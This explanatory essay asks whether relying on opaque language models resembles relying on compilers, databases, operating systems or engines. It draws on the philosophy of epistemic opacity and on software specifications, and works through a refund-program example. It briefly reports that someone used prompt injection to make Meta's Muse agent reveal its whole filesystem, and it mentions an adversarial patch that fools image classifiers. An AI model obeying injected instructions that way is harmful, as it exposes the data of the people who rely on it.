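# Relying on AI Tools Whose Workings Cannot Be Inspected: Language Models Compared with Operating Systems, Databases, Compilers and Engines

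## What a black box is, and which systems are being compared

A black box is a system whose user knows what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. The term is now used mostly about artificial intelligence, especially language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. Firms build products on these models even though neither the firms nor the developers fully understand how a model produces a given answer. Defenders of this practice reply that hardly anyone has looked inside their operating system, database or car engine either. The strength of that reply depends on who could inspect each of these systems and what they would learn.

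### The term

The idea comes from electrical engineering. Wordorigins.org, in its entry *black box*, quotes a 1949 article from the *Bell System Technical Journal* that treats the transistor as a black box, measuring its electrical behaviour at the terminals and leaving out the physics. This was a choice, since Bell's own physicists had invented the transistor not long before. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes from the philosopher Meskhidze a distinction between a model that is opaque in itself and "black boxing" as a method, in which a scientist ignores details that do not matter for the purpose at hand. A programmer who uses a database without thinking about how it arranges records on the disk is black boxing in this sense, since those details are available to anyone who wants them.

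In the 1950s and 1960s, as Petrick recounts in *Building the Black Box*, the concept of the black box was taken up by cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) has a chapter on it, in which an engineer is given a sealed box with terminals, applies any voltages he likes, observes the output, and deduces what he can about the contents. Sometimes this happened literally, as when a secret bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. Ashby thought people also faced the same problem in everyday life. For example, a child learning to work a door handle cannot see the mechanism that moves the latch.

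Ashby pictured the investigator as a ship's engineer with a row of levers and a row of dials, who writes down each input and output in order. Everything one can learn from the box is in that record. It may show that the same input in the same state always leads to the same result or, failing that, that the averages hold steady. It cannot show how the box works inside. Ashby's example is a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both on, which an electrician could wire in endlessly many ways, all identical from outside. So any finite record fits many different mechanisms, some of which would behave differently on an input nobody has tried.

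The opposite of a black box is a white box, a term Wiener used in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948) for a circuit whose builder has fixed the relation between input and output beforehand, following "a definite structural plan". He also described an intermediate case, in which a bank of white boxes receives the same random noise as a black box and adjusts its own settings until it behaves like the black box, though the two may have quite different internal structures. A language model looks more like this device than like a simple black or white box. Its makers know how its parts are arranged, but an automatic adjustment set the relation between input and output.

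The political use of the term is more recent. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) credits Frank Pasquale with popularizing it in 2015, for systems whose inputs and outputs we can observe although "we cannot tell how one becomes the other". Critics now use the metaphor both to say that people don't understand how a system works and to object that powerful organisations escape scrutiny. These are separate problems, since a company could publish everything it has about a system and readers might still not understand it.

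### Opaque to whom, and why

Philosophers call the missing knowledge epistemic opacity, and many of them start from a definition by Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque "relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". A car engine is opaque to its driver but not to the engineer who designed it, and the driver could change that by studying engines. Not knowing one relevant element is enough for opacity, but ignorance of irrelevant details, such as the colour of the cylinder block, does not count. Humphreys also let relevance vary with the person, so a step in a proof that one mathematician needs to see may be too trivial to matter to another.

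Taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every modern machine opaque to nearly everyone. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to an agent X when it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know all the relevant elements of the process, however much X studies. He thought most of computational science was like this, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

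Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks speed isn't what makes a computation opaque. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards. That seems right, and it applies to ordinary software too. A compiler may run millions of steps in a second, but a programmer can halt it at any of them and find out what the step is for.

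One person doesn't have to understand the whole system, either. Schliesser's *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recalls an example from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines. During the French Revolution, teams of human computers produced large mathematical tables. Each person did one step and needed to understand only that step. The whole process was opaque to them but not to the master mathematician who had planned it. Most big software projects have nobody who understands the whole. They work because somebody understands each part and somebody has written down how the parts fit together.

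The reasons for opacity matter as much as its extent, because they call for different remedies. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons, using spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems as examples. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps the workings to itself, and disclosure would fix it. The second is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code even when it is public, but they can learn or hire someone who can. The third is complexity that comes with machine learning itself. The system's calculations do not match the way people reason, so even experts with full access cannot follow them.

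In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) draw a slightly different distinction, between opacity in practice and opacity in principle, and find both in language models. Some opacity in practice is just due to a lack of time. If a developer retrains a model every few months or weeks, a new version may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

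Software written by people can be complex too. Creel discusses climate models, which programmers have built up over the years from separate models of cloud, ice, ocean and vegetation. To make these work together, programmers add kludges, local fixes that have no theoretical basis and are hard to understand and maintain. Old operating systems presumably contain many of them. The line between engineered software and learned systems is therefore less sharp than the word "engineered" suggests, although a kludge is still written by a person and can be found by someone else.

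Knowing how a system works in general is different from knowing why it gave a particular output. A mechanic who knows how petrol engines work may not know why one of them stalled. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the abstract procedure that a program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that procedure. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have any of these without the others. Creel adds that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. The makers of a language model know the learning algorithm very well because they wrote it.

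### Four engineered systems

An operating system, such as Linux or Windows, manages how programs share a computer's processor time, memory, files and devices. A program has to go through the operating system to read a file or send a message over the network. Anyone can read the source code of Linux. It runs to tens of millions of lines, and no one knows all of it, but maintainers are responsible for particular parts. Microsoft shows the source code of Windows only to its own staff and selected outsiders, so anyone else would need access to the code before their skill at reading it mattered.

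A database stores records and lets users query them. The user specifies what to find, such as every refund above 100 euros in March, and the database software determines the steps for finding it. Many databases can show the steps they chose. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, is open source, while Oracle keeps the code of its flagship database closed.

A compiler translates code that people can read into the numerical instructions that a processor executes, which people can barely read. It rearranges and deletes a good deal of the code to make the program faster, so its output can look very different from what the programmer wrote. Still, a person wrote every rule that the compiler applies, and a developer can inspect the half-translated program between stages. GCC and LLVM, the two best-known compiler projects for the language C, publish their source code.

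The engine in a car burns fuel in cylinders, and the expanding gas pushes pistons that turn a shaft. Its manufacturer has the drawings and a mechanic can take it apart. The small computer that times fuel and spark in a modern engine is another matter: the manufacturer usually keeps that program secret, and the mechanic sees fault codes. (Programmers also speak of game engines and search engines, which are software. The engine in the comparison with language models is mainly the mechanical one.)

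### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a very large formula. Its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, start out random. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put the count at millions for a typical machine-learning model and trillions for the largest neural networks. Training sets them as follows. A program cuts text into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and feeds the network a passage. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then looks up the real next token and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave it:

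penalty = −ln *p*

The penalty is 0 if the network gave the right token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. The program uses calculus to find which way a small change to each weight would reduce the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that has to pass tests.

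Nobody chooses the individual weights, and Buijsman and Durán point out that there are too many for anyone to watch the process directly. The result also depends on chance. Søgaard (2024) notes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that two networks with different random starting weights will learn from different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order.

Running the finished model is simpler. The software splits the user's prompt into tokens, turns the tokens into lists of numbers, and passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition, with some simple non-linear steps in between. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Partway through a line of code, one token might get 0.7, another 0.2, and thousands of others might share the rest. The software usually picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the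 text, and repeats the calculation for the next.

Whoever holds the weights can see all of this. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while those of a hosted model, which users reach only through its supplier's servers, stay with the supplier. Whoever has them can print every intermediate number and, in principle, check every multiplication by hand. None of the arithmetic is hidden, yet it does not explain the answers, because scientists who know every parameter of a large network still cannot easily match the activity of its parts to anything they recognise in the data (Beisbart and Räz, 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). Nor are the numbers a unique encoding of what the network does. Søgaard observes that the ten units of a single layer can be reordered in more than 3.5 million equivalent ways. Ashby made much the same point about relays, though his box was closed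 and the network can be inspected.

Boge (2025) argues that AI systems have a dimension of opacity that complex simulations, such as climate models, lack. People may lose track of how a simulation produced its result, but they know what they put into it. With a trained network, they do not know "what was learned" (Boge, quoted in Søgaard). Researchers can recover some of what a network has learned, but not yet most of it. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, still reports that computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give the outputs they do.

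### A program that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop wants to automate its refunds. An employee describes the task to a hosted coding model, a language model its supplier has trained heavily on programming. The model writes the program, and the shop compiles it with GCC and runs it on a Linux machine, where the shop keeps its records in a PostgreSQL database.

| Layer | Its part in a refund | Who can see into it |
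|---|---|---|
| Coding model | Wrote the program; takes no part in running it | The supplier has the weights, but cannot read off them why the model wrote a given line |
| Refund program | Looks up the order, works out the amount, orders the payment | The firm, and any programmer it shows the text to |
| Compiler | Turned the program into machine instructions | Anyone who can read its source code |
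| Operating system | Gives the program processor time, memory and a network connection | Anyone who can read its source code; maintainers know it part by part |
| Database | Stores the orders and the refunds already paid | Anyone who can read its source code |

The firm has probably not looked inside any of these. It treats the compiler, the operating system and the database as black boxes by choice or, at worst, because it lacks the skill to inspect them. The refund program is a little different, because the firm may well be the only party that could read it, and if its staff haven't, probably nobody has. But the program is ordinary code, so if it refunds the list price to a customer who bought at a discount, a programmer can find the line responsible. The supplier's engineers would mostly have to guess why the model wrote that line, even though they can see every weight.

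## The argument that everyone already relies on black boxes

People who defend language models by pointing to operating systems and car engines are making roughly this argument:

1. People rely every day on tools whose workings they cannot inspect.
2. It is reasonable for them to do so.
3. Language models are tools of this kind.
4. So it can be reasonable to rely on language models.

The conclusion rules out only the view that opacity alone makes reliance a mistake. Someone could accept the conclusion and still think that a particular model is far too unreliable for a particular job.

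Whether the argument works depends on who "cannot inspect" the tool. If the user can't, premises 1 and 3 are plainly true, but premise 2 may be true only because someone else can. If nobody can, language models nearly fit the description, but compilers and databases don't, so they no longer support premise 2. The argument needs "cannot inspect" to mean the same thing in all three premises, and its usual examples don't support all three under either meaning.

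### Fridges, bicycles and pills

Both readings appear in the comments on Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber. Schliesser uses "Humphreys opacity" to mean epistemic opacity to the person responsible for a decision, who can't follow the steps in time to act. A commenter called joeyjoejoe, who didn't know how cars, televisions, phones, MRI machines, mountain bikes or the pasteurisation of milk worked, asked whether the term applied to those too. Schliesser answered that opacity depends on who is responsible, and so on the circumstances. With a fridge, the owner is presumably responsible for shutting the door, and the manufacturer, which knows how compressors work, is responsible for the compressor.

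Another commenter, oldster, thought the test was whether the relevant experts can work out why a system failed, and called the user's own ignorance "entirely irrelevant to the question". If part of a mountain bike breaks, someone can usually trace the break to a manufacturing defect. If a batch of milk spoils, dairy experts can find out what went wrong with the pasteurisation.

This reply accepts premises 1 and 2 and denies premise 3. It seems right about fridges, though "entirely irrelevant" is too strong. A driver who can't tell that the brakes are wearing out is in danger however much the mechanic knows. A commenter called "J, not that one" distinguished transparency for the people who debug a system from transparency for its users, and said that language models seem to lack both. Experts' ability to explain failures also doesn't make failures rare, and someone deciding whether to rely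 on a tool also wants to know how often it fails.

Medicine is a better example than fridges for a defender of language models. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) recounts an online argument about whether the law should forbid an AI surgeon that works as a black box. Peter Wang, the head of the software company Anaconda, pointed out that if black boxes are the worry, "we already have those: medicine". Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. So premise 2 can be true even on the stronger reading, where nobody understands the tool. But in that case, evidence from earlier patients justifies taking the pill, and the defender would need evidence of comparable quality for language models.

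There are also some complex engineered systems that nobody fully understands. In Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), Lorin Hochstein collects remarks on this theme, including Simon Wardley's warning about building things without understanding how they work. Hochstein often writes about such systems. Yet in the same blog's *LLMs are weird, man* (2025), he claims that our failure to understand language models is "different in kind", because researchers have to build a second, simpler model just to study the first. Different people understand different parts of an ordinary large system, whereas there is much about a language model that nobody understands.

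Jonathan, a commenter on Schliesser's post who works in operations research, described another difference. Part of his job is explaining mathematical models to the people who make decisions with them. With a traditional optimisation model, an expert can show how the inputs led to the result in a specific case. A typical machine-learning model is harder to explain, but its makers at least trained it to answer one particular question and measured how well it did so. A language model's makers trained it to predict text, tuned it against measures that outsiders don't know, and then offered it to people who want help with almost anything. This difference also weakens the aspirin comparison, because a drug trial tests a drug for a stated condition.

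### Going down the stack

Hans (2026), a software architect, answers the same challenge from a programmer's point of view in *Understanding how software works*. Hans had complained that developers are losing their understanding of how software works. An imagined reader objects that Hans builds on "layers and layers of software, firmware and hardware" and surely doesn't understand them all the way down. Hans admits this, but gives two reasons why it doesn't matter much.

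The first reason is that the layers have specifications and contracts, which state what each layer will do for the one above. A programmer who knows what a layer will do rarely needs to know how it does it. The second is that Hans could "go down the stack in principle", because each layer is deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always gives the same output. If a layer violates its specification, that is a bug, and because the layer behaves consistently, someone can find the bug and fix it.

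Hans grants that there are exceptions. In a program that does several things at once, the result may depend on which part finishes first, and bugs caused by this are at least ten times harder to deal with. But programmers can usually still understand them at the layer they are working on.

Hans argues that software development with AI has neither property. Although the generated code is in a programming language that has a specification, there is no specification for the step from an English description to that code, so a disappointing result isn't a bug in the same sense. Nor can the programmer find out why the model produced it. By contrast, Hans could investigate a suspected fault in the Java compiler by reading its source code, asking one of its developers for help, or paying somebody to look. Once someone has fixed the fault, it usually stays fixed. These options exist "because we as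 an industry understand these things". Hans believes that nobody understands language models in this way, including the people who build them.

Hans gives a recent example of the consequences, in which someone got Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, to reveal the entire contents of its filesystem. Security researchers had identified prompt injection (tricking a model with instructions hidden in its input) as a risk years earlier. This is weaker evidence than Hans takes it to be, because conventional software leaks files too, and conventional access controls can stop an agent from reading a file whatever anyone says to it. The compiler example is more persuasive because it concerns what people can do after they find a fault.

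Hans will probably never repair a compiler, but being able to do so in principle is still worth something, because other people do repair compilers and every user benefits. It is worth less with a closed product. A programmer who suspects a fault in Oracle's database can't inspect its source code and has to ask Oracle. Hans would then be relying on what Oracle's engineers understand, just as joeyjoejoe relies on the makers of the fridge.

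It also matters whether the model writes the shop's refund program or decides the refunds itself. The program is ordinary code, so a programmer can trace a wrong refund down the stack much as Hans describes. Not knowing why the model wrote the faulty line is a nuisance the shop can tolerate if its staff read the code. If the shop instead asked a language model to decide each refund, its staff would have no code to read for that decision, and Hans's objection would apply in full.

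### Trusting what someone else understands

Hans's "we as an industry" raises the question of how one person's understanding can justify another person's reliance. Hardwig (1985) gives the standard account in *Epistemic Dependence*. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and he thinks such beliefs can be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reason to think A has investigated it properly. Then B has good reason to believe the claim too, even if B could never carry out A's investigation or follow A's reasoning. Hardwig adds that B would often be irrational to insist on thinking for himself, since his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

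Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported on 47 events involving charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then examined the pictures. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things at second hand or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any single member.

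He attaches a condition, though. One person may rely on a second who relies on a third, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. GCC, the compiler in the refund example, meets this condition because the shop trusts the people who package the compiler, they trust its maintainers, and for each part of it some maintainer has the evidence. For the coding model, the chain runs to the supplier, and it isn't obvious what evidence its engineers have. They can't say how the model writes a program, but they may have plenty of test results showing that the programs usually work. If the claim is just that the model usually writes working programs, test results are evidence for it, and Hardwig's condition is met. A critic who wants to use Hardwig's argument against language models has to add that somebody in the chain must understand the tool.

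Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, writes about scientists who use image classifiers and similar systems. She starts from the widely held view that scientists have to trust one another, not just rely on one another. She takes the distinction from the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trust can be betrayed while reliance can only be disappointed. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, not the bridge itself, because a bridge can't betray them. In the same way, Koskinen argues, a scientist may use an instrument that is opaque to her as long as somebody understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust.

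Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI breaks this arrangement. If no human can fully grasp how a system reaches its results, its developers can't either, so nobody can take informed responsibility for it. The system can't take responsibility for itself, so a scientist who uses it is relying on it blindly. Koskinen accepts premise 2 for ordinary instruments, but she thinks it depends on there being someone who can vouch for the instrument, and nobody can do that for an essentially opaque system.

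One of Koskinen's illustrations is a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked less silly. Koskinen also worries about choices that involve values. A tumour classifier, for example, has to balance missed cancers against false alarms, and a scientist can't ask it to justify that balance. The argument depends on the opacity being essential, so it would no longer hold if researchers learned to read these networks well enough.

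Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which Peters thinks demands too much. Parents often have no idea why their three-year-old does what he does, and his brain is more complex than any AI system, yet they are commonly liable for the damage he causes. Peters then applies Koskinen's standard to researchers. Neither a researcher nor her colleagues fully understand her mind, so nobody could take responsibility for her conclusions, "which seems absurd". Peters also fears that the standard would give AI companies an excuse.

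The example of the child isn't very convincing, because making parents pay for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her response of May 2024, which Peters quotes. She agreed that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque tools, but denied that they can take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them. That requires someone who can explain on request how the tool arrived at its classifications.

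In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters answers with the case of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques in the image, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Peters argues that an AI classifier's diagnosis could be supported in much the same way, with the help of software that highlights the features of the image that most affected it. Developers can check the highlighting by masking those features and seeing whether the classifier becomes less accurate. Some uncertainty about what really caused the diagnosis would remain, as it does with the neuroradiologist. Peters suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so a scientist might trust research based on AI somewhat less than other research without rejecting it.

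This seems a better position than all-or-nothing trust, but it helps defenders of language models less than it may appear to. Peters's second meaning of responsibility requires that developers can make the system reliable, and premise 3 doesn't establish that they can. Peters also concedes that current methods of explanation "may still have a long way to go" before they meet his conditions. His examples are classifiers, which answer one narrow question, and it is less clear what would correspond to the highlighted plaques when a model has written a two-thousand-line program.

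### Human minds are opaque too

Peters's point about researchers suggests another version of the original argument, in which the black boxes we already rely on are people rather than fridges. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schliesser's post, thought that relying on a language model involves much the same kind of opacity as relying on a human expert. Easwaran added that earlier waves of computerisation had made work more transparent, and that language models are partly undoing this. Oldster's reply doesn't work against this version, because no specialist can inspect an accountant's brain and find the step that went wrong. *Human black boxes* (2023) gives the example of football coaches who have watched more than 10,000 hours of the game and can judge what is happening on the pitch, but can't necessarily put it into words.

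Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Officials who decide on loans or bail can give reasons, but these are often rationalisations after the fact, and the real causes may include a hunch or whether the applicant had shaved. Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demands for the software's inner workings because nobody makes the same demand of judges. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

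Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, they don't necessarily deserve the same treatment, because the hidden processes may be more dangerous in one case than in the other. Those in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, while AI systems differ widely in their data and goals and change quickly. Hill's main example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but the point also applies to ordinary mistakes. A manager who can't see inside a bookkeeper's mind still knows that bookkeepers transpose digits and get careless when they are tired, and can arrange checks for those errors. Users could also learn a language model's typical mistakes if its supplier left it unchanged for long enough.

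Despite his reply to Koskinen, Peters doesn't think people and AI are equally opaque either. He argued this in 2023, and in his first reply to her he still grants the main difference, which is that people who give a reason for a decision usually commit themselves to acting on it in future. If an employee refuses a refund because the receipt is missing, she will hear complaints if she then refunds the next customer who has no receipt. So even a reason she made up after the decision can become her real reason in later cases.

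Some experimental evidence supports this. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. Defenders of equal opacity cite this result, but when the researchers later offered the same pairs again, people tended to pick the face they had defended.

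An explanation program attached to a classifier has no such effect, because it describes the classifier without changing it. Language models complicate Peters's argument slightly, because a reason the model states becomes part of its input for the rest of the conversation. That may make the model more consistent for a while, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and a new conversation normally starts without the stated reason.

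Koskinen answers the charge of double standards differently. Scientists, she says, accept a claim because of a public justification that others can examine, not because of what went on in the mind of the person who made it. The justification needn't resemble the thinking that led to the claim. A mathematician may find a theorem in a dream, provided the proof holds up. Peters objects that researchers' stated reasons may be rationalisations too. That matters little for a proof, which is either valid or not, but it matters a good deal for the neuroradiologist, whose trained eye is part of the evidence.

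Koskinen accepts that scientists can safely use opaque AI to come up with hypotheses if they justify the hypotheses separately. The program that the coding model wrote for the shop is rather like such a hypothesis, because a programmer can check it without caring how the model arrived at it, as she would check a colleague's program. If the shop had asked a model to judge which customers were lying about broken goods, it would have only the model's verdict to rely on. An experienced clerk's verdict might be no easier to explain, but the shop would know roughly what sort of mistakes to expect.

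## Specifications and repeatability

Hans did not worry about the layers beneath a program because they have specifications and are deterministic. A specification states what a system must do for every permitted input, so people can judge whether its behaviour is correct. Determinism only makes the behaviour repeatable, and a deterministic system may give the same wrong answer every time. A supplier can make a language model deterministic with some effort, but nobody knows how to specify what it should answer to every request.

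### What a specification lets a user ignore

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) makes the classic argument for hiding the inside of a program from other programmers. Its example is a small program that makes an index by reading lines of text, producing every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and sorting the results alphabetically. Parnas divided this program in two ways into modules, which are parts that different people can write. In the conventional design, each module did one step of the processing, and all of them worked directly on the lines as stored in memory, four characters to a unit. In the other design, only one module depended on how the lines were stored, and the rest had to call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 10.

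If the programmers later decide to stop packing the characters, they have to change every module of the conventional program but only one module of the other. Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides a design decision, and its interface reveals "as little as possible about its inner workings". The details are deliberately hidden from other programmers so that they can't come to depend on them. Parnas thought even his own better design revealed too much. He had specified the order in which the rearranged lines would appear, which nobody needed to know, and he counted this as a design error because it ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

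A C program, for example, gets memory by calling a function named malloc with the number of bytes it needs. The Open Group's *malloc* (2024), a page of the POSIX standard for operating systems, specifies what the program gets back. If the call succeeds, the program receives the address of a block that overlaps no other object and starts where any basic type of data can be stored. If there isn't enough space, it receives a null pointer, a special value meaning "no address". The standard deliberately does not specify where successive blocks lie or what a new block contains.

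The specification of malloc doesn't promise that new blocks of memory are full of zeros, so a programmer who assumes they are has made a mistake, even if it happens to be true on her machine. If two blocks overlap, the mistake is in malloc and she can report it. She can judge both cases without knowing how malloc searches for free space, and people have written several very different versions of malloc.

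The Java Language Specification does the same for a whole language. Its section *Evaluation Order* requires a program to evaluate the left side of an addition before the right, although it advises programmers not to rely too heavily on this. *Additive Operators (+ and -) for Numeric Types* specifies that when a sum is too large for its type, the program keeps only the low-order bits. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits, so 2,147,483,647 + 1 gives −2,147,483,648. A shop that used such an integer to total its refunds in cents would get a wrong result above about 21 million euros. Programmers rarely want this behaviour, but they can learn about it from the specification before running anything.

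### Two refunds at once

A database's specification matters most when transactions run at the same time. A transaction is a group of reads and writes whose changes either all take effect, in which case the transaction commits, or are all discarded. Its isolation level determines how much it can see of other transactions running alongside it. The *Transaction Isolation* chapter of PostgreSQL's manual defines the levels. Under Read Committed, the default, each query sees only data that other transactions committed before the query began, so two queries in the same transaction may see different data. Under Repeatable Read, all the queries in a transaction see the same snapshot. Under Serializable, the transactions that commit have the same effect as if they had run one at a time in some order.

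Suppose a customer paid the shop 100 euros for an order, and the shop's rules forbid refunding more than that. The customer requests an 80-euro refund on the website. At the same moment, an employee on the phone with the customer's husband enters an 80-euro refund for the same order. Each request starts a transaction that adds up the order's earlier refunds, checks that the new one keeps the total within 100 euros, and inserts a row to record it.

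Under Read Committed, both transactions may add up the earlier refunds before either has committed. Both find a total of zero and accept the new refund, so the couple receive 160 euros. Repeatable Read doesn't help, because each transaction reads a snapshot taken before the other refund, and the two insert separate rows, so neither overwrites the other's work. Under Serializable, PostgreSQL also tracks what each transaction has read. It lets one commit and cancels the other with an error, because running them one after the other could not have produced both refunds. The refund program then retries the cancelled transaction, finds 80 euros of earlier refunds, and rejects the request. The PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* page works through the same problem with a bank customer who has 500 dollars in each of two accounts and tries to withdraw 900 from each at the same time.

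To get this protection, the programmer has to request Serializable for every transaction that deals with refunds and write code to retry transactions that fail. The program also mustn't send the money before the transaction commits, because PostgreSQL can't reverse a bank transfer when it discards a row. A programmer who follows these rules doesn't need to know how PostgreSQL detects the conflict. Testers have found databases that violate guarantees of this kind, and they could call the violations bugs only because the guarantees specified what the databases should do.

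### Where abstractions leak

In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote, "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction is a simplified picture of something complicated, and it leaks when the user has to deal with the complications anyway. For example, TCP, the protocol that carries email, delivers data complete and in order over a network that may lose, damage or reorder it. It checks what arrives and resends missing pieces, but it can't deliver anything if the cable is cut.

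Database abstractions leak too, and some queries run thousands of times slower than others that mean the same thing. In some databases of the time, a query that required a=b and b=c ran dramatically faster if the user added a=c, although the answer stayed the same. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls Spolsky's law "overly dogmatic" and points out that nobody could maintain large programs without abstractions.

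In most of Spolsky's examples, the software meets its specification, and the leak comes from something the specification leaves open. The definition of a query language, for instance, fixes the answer but not the time it takes to get it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a more serious example. Cryptographic code has to take the same time whatever secret it is handling, or an attacker can work out the secret from the timing. Most programming languages have no way to express this requirement, so a compiler could make the code faster and preserve its meaning exactly, yet leave it insecure. Trail of Bits has written extensions to LLVM that let programmers require constant timing.

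When an abstraction leaks, somebody has to examine the layer beneath it. Spolsky's database user opens the query plan to see which steps the software chose. He thought the code-generating tools of his day saved programmers work but didn't spare them from learning, because people who couldn't have written the code themselves were unable to fix it when it failed. Similarly, the employee who had a model write the refund program can get by without knowing about isolation levels until the shop issues the same refund twice.

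### Is a language model a new kind of compiler?

Vivek Haldar, a software engineer, is more hopeful about code generation. In *LLMs are compilers*, he describes a language model as a compiler that translates English into a programming language. Programmers used to write machine instructions by hand and stopped when compilers became good enough. Haldar cites a study in which Copilot, an early coding assistant, solved half of the beginners' exercises on the first attempt and 60% of the rest after someone reworded the problem, or about 80% in all. Models have since improved greatly, as he predicted. He also expected them to eventually become as reliable as compilers, so that programmers would no longer need to look at the code.

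Trail of Bits heard similar predictions at a conference of AI engineers in late 2025 and objected to comparing language models with compilers. A compiler can use different instructions to implement a program, but failing to preserve the program's meaning is a bug. Compilers are also deterministic. Language models guarantee neither property, and the same prompt entered twice will often produce different code.

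Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* responds to the point about determinism by arguing that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Ordinary computing is also full of unpredictability, since nobody knows exactly when a program will clear unused memory or in what order its parallel threads will run. Programmers cope with this, and Haldar argues that they can do the same with language models by writing detailed specifications, testing the output, and feeding the errors back to the model.

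TCP is the sort of system Haldar has in mind, but it works because the receiving computer can check whether data has arrived intact without knowing what the data means. Nobody can check whether a refund program does what the shop wants until someone has worked out what that is. Haldar's own list of techniques starts with clear specifications, so his reply depends on the very thing the comparison with compilers lacks. Most of his examples of unpredictability are also harmless in a way that a language model's unpredictability isn't. For example, a program may free unused memory at any moment, but this doesn't change the result that the programming language guarantees.

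Isaac Van Doren also rejects the comparison with compilers, but he thinks other critics are wrong to blame nondeterminism. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, he imagines a compiler that chooses registers, the small storage slots inside a processor, at random. To add a price and a tax, it might put them in registers 3 and 5 today and in registers 7 and 2 tomorrow. Ten independent choices among eight registers would allow more than a billion translations of the same program. All of them would add the price and the tax correctly, so users would have no reason to trust this compiler less than an ordinary one.

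Van Doren then does the reverse and makes a language model deterministic. He set a small Llama model to always pick the most probable token, or to draw the same random numbers each time, and got the same one-sentence story about a broken robot on every run. If the shop did this with a model that wrote a faulty refund function, it would get the same faulty function however often it asked. He thinks the difference is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." Semantics are the rules that determine what a program means. The Java Language Specification devotes 892 pages to them. Prompts have no such rules, which is also why Hans doesn't call a disappointing result a bug.

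Van Doren seems right that determinism doesn't make a tool trustworthy, but he goes too far in calling it "completely irrelevant". Programmers usually track down a fault by making it happen again. If a model decides refunds itself, determinism also matters to customers, because without it two people with identical claims may get different answers.

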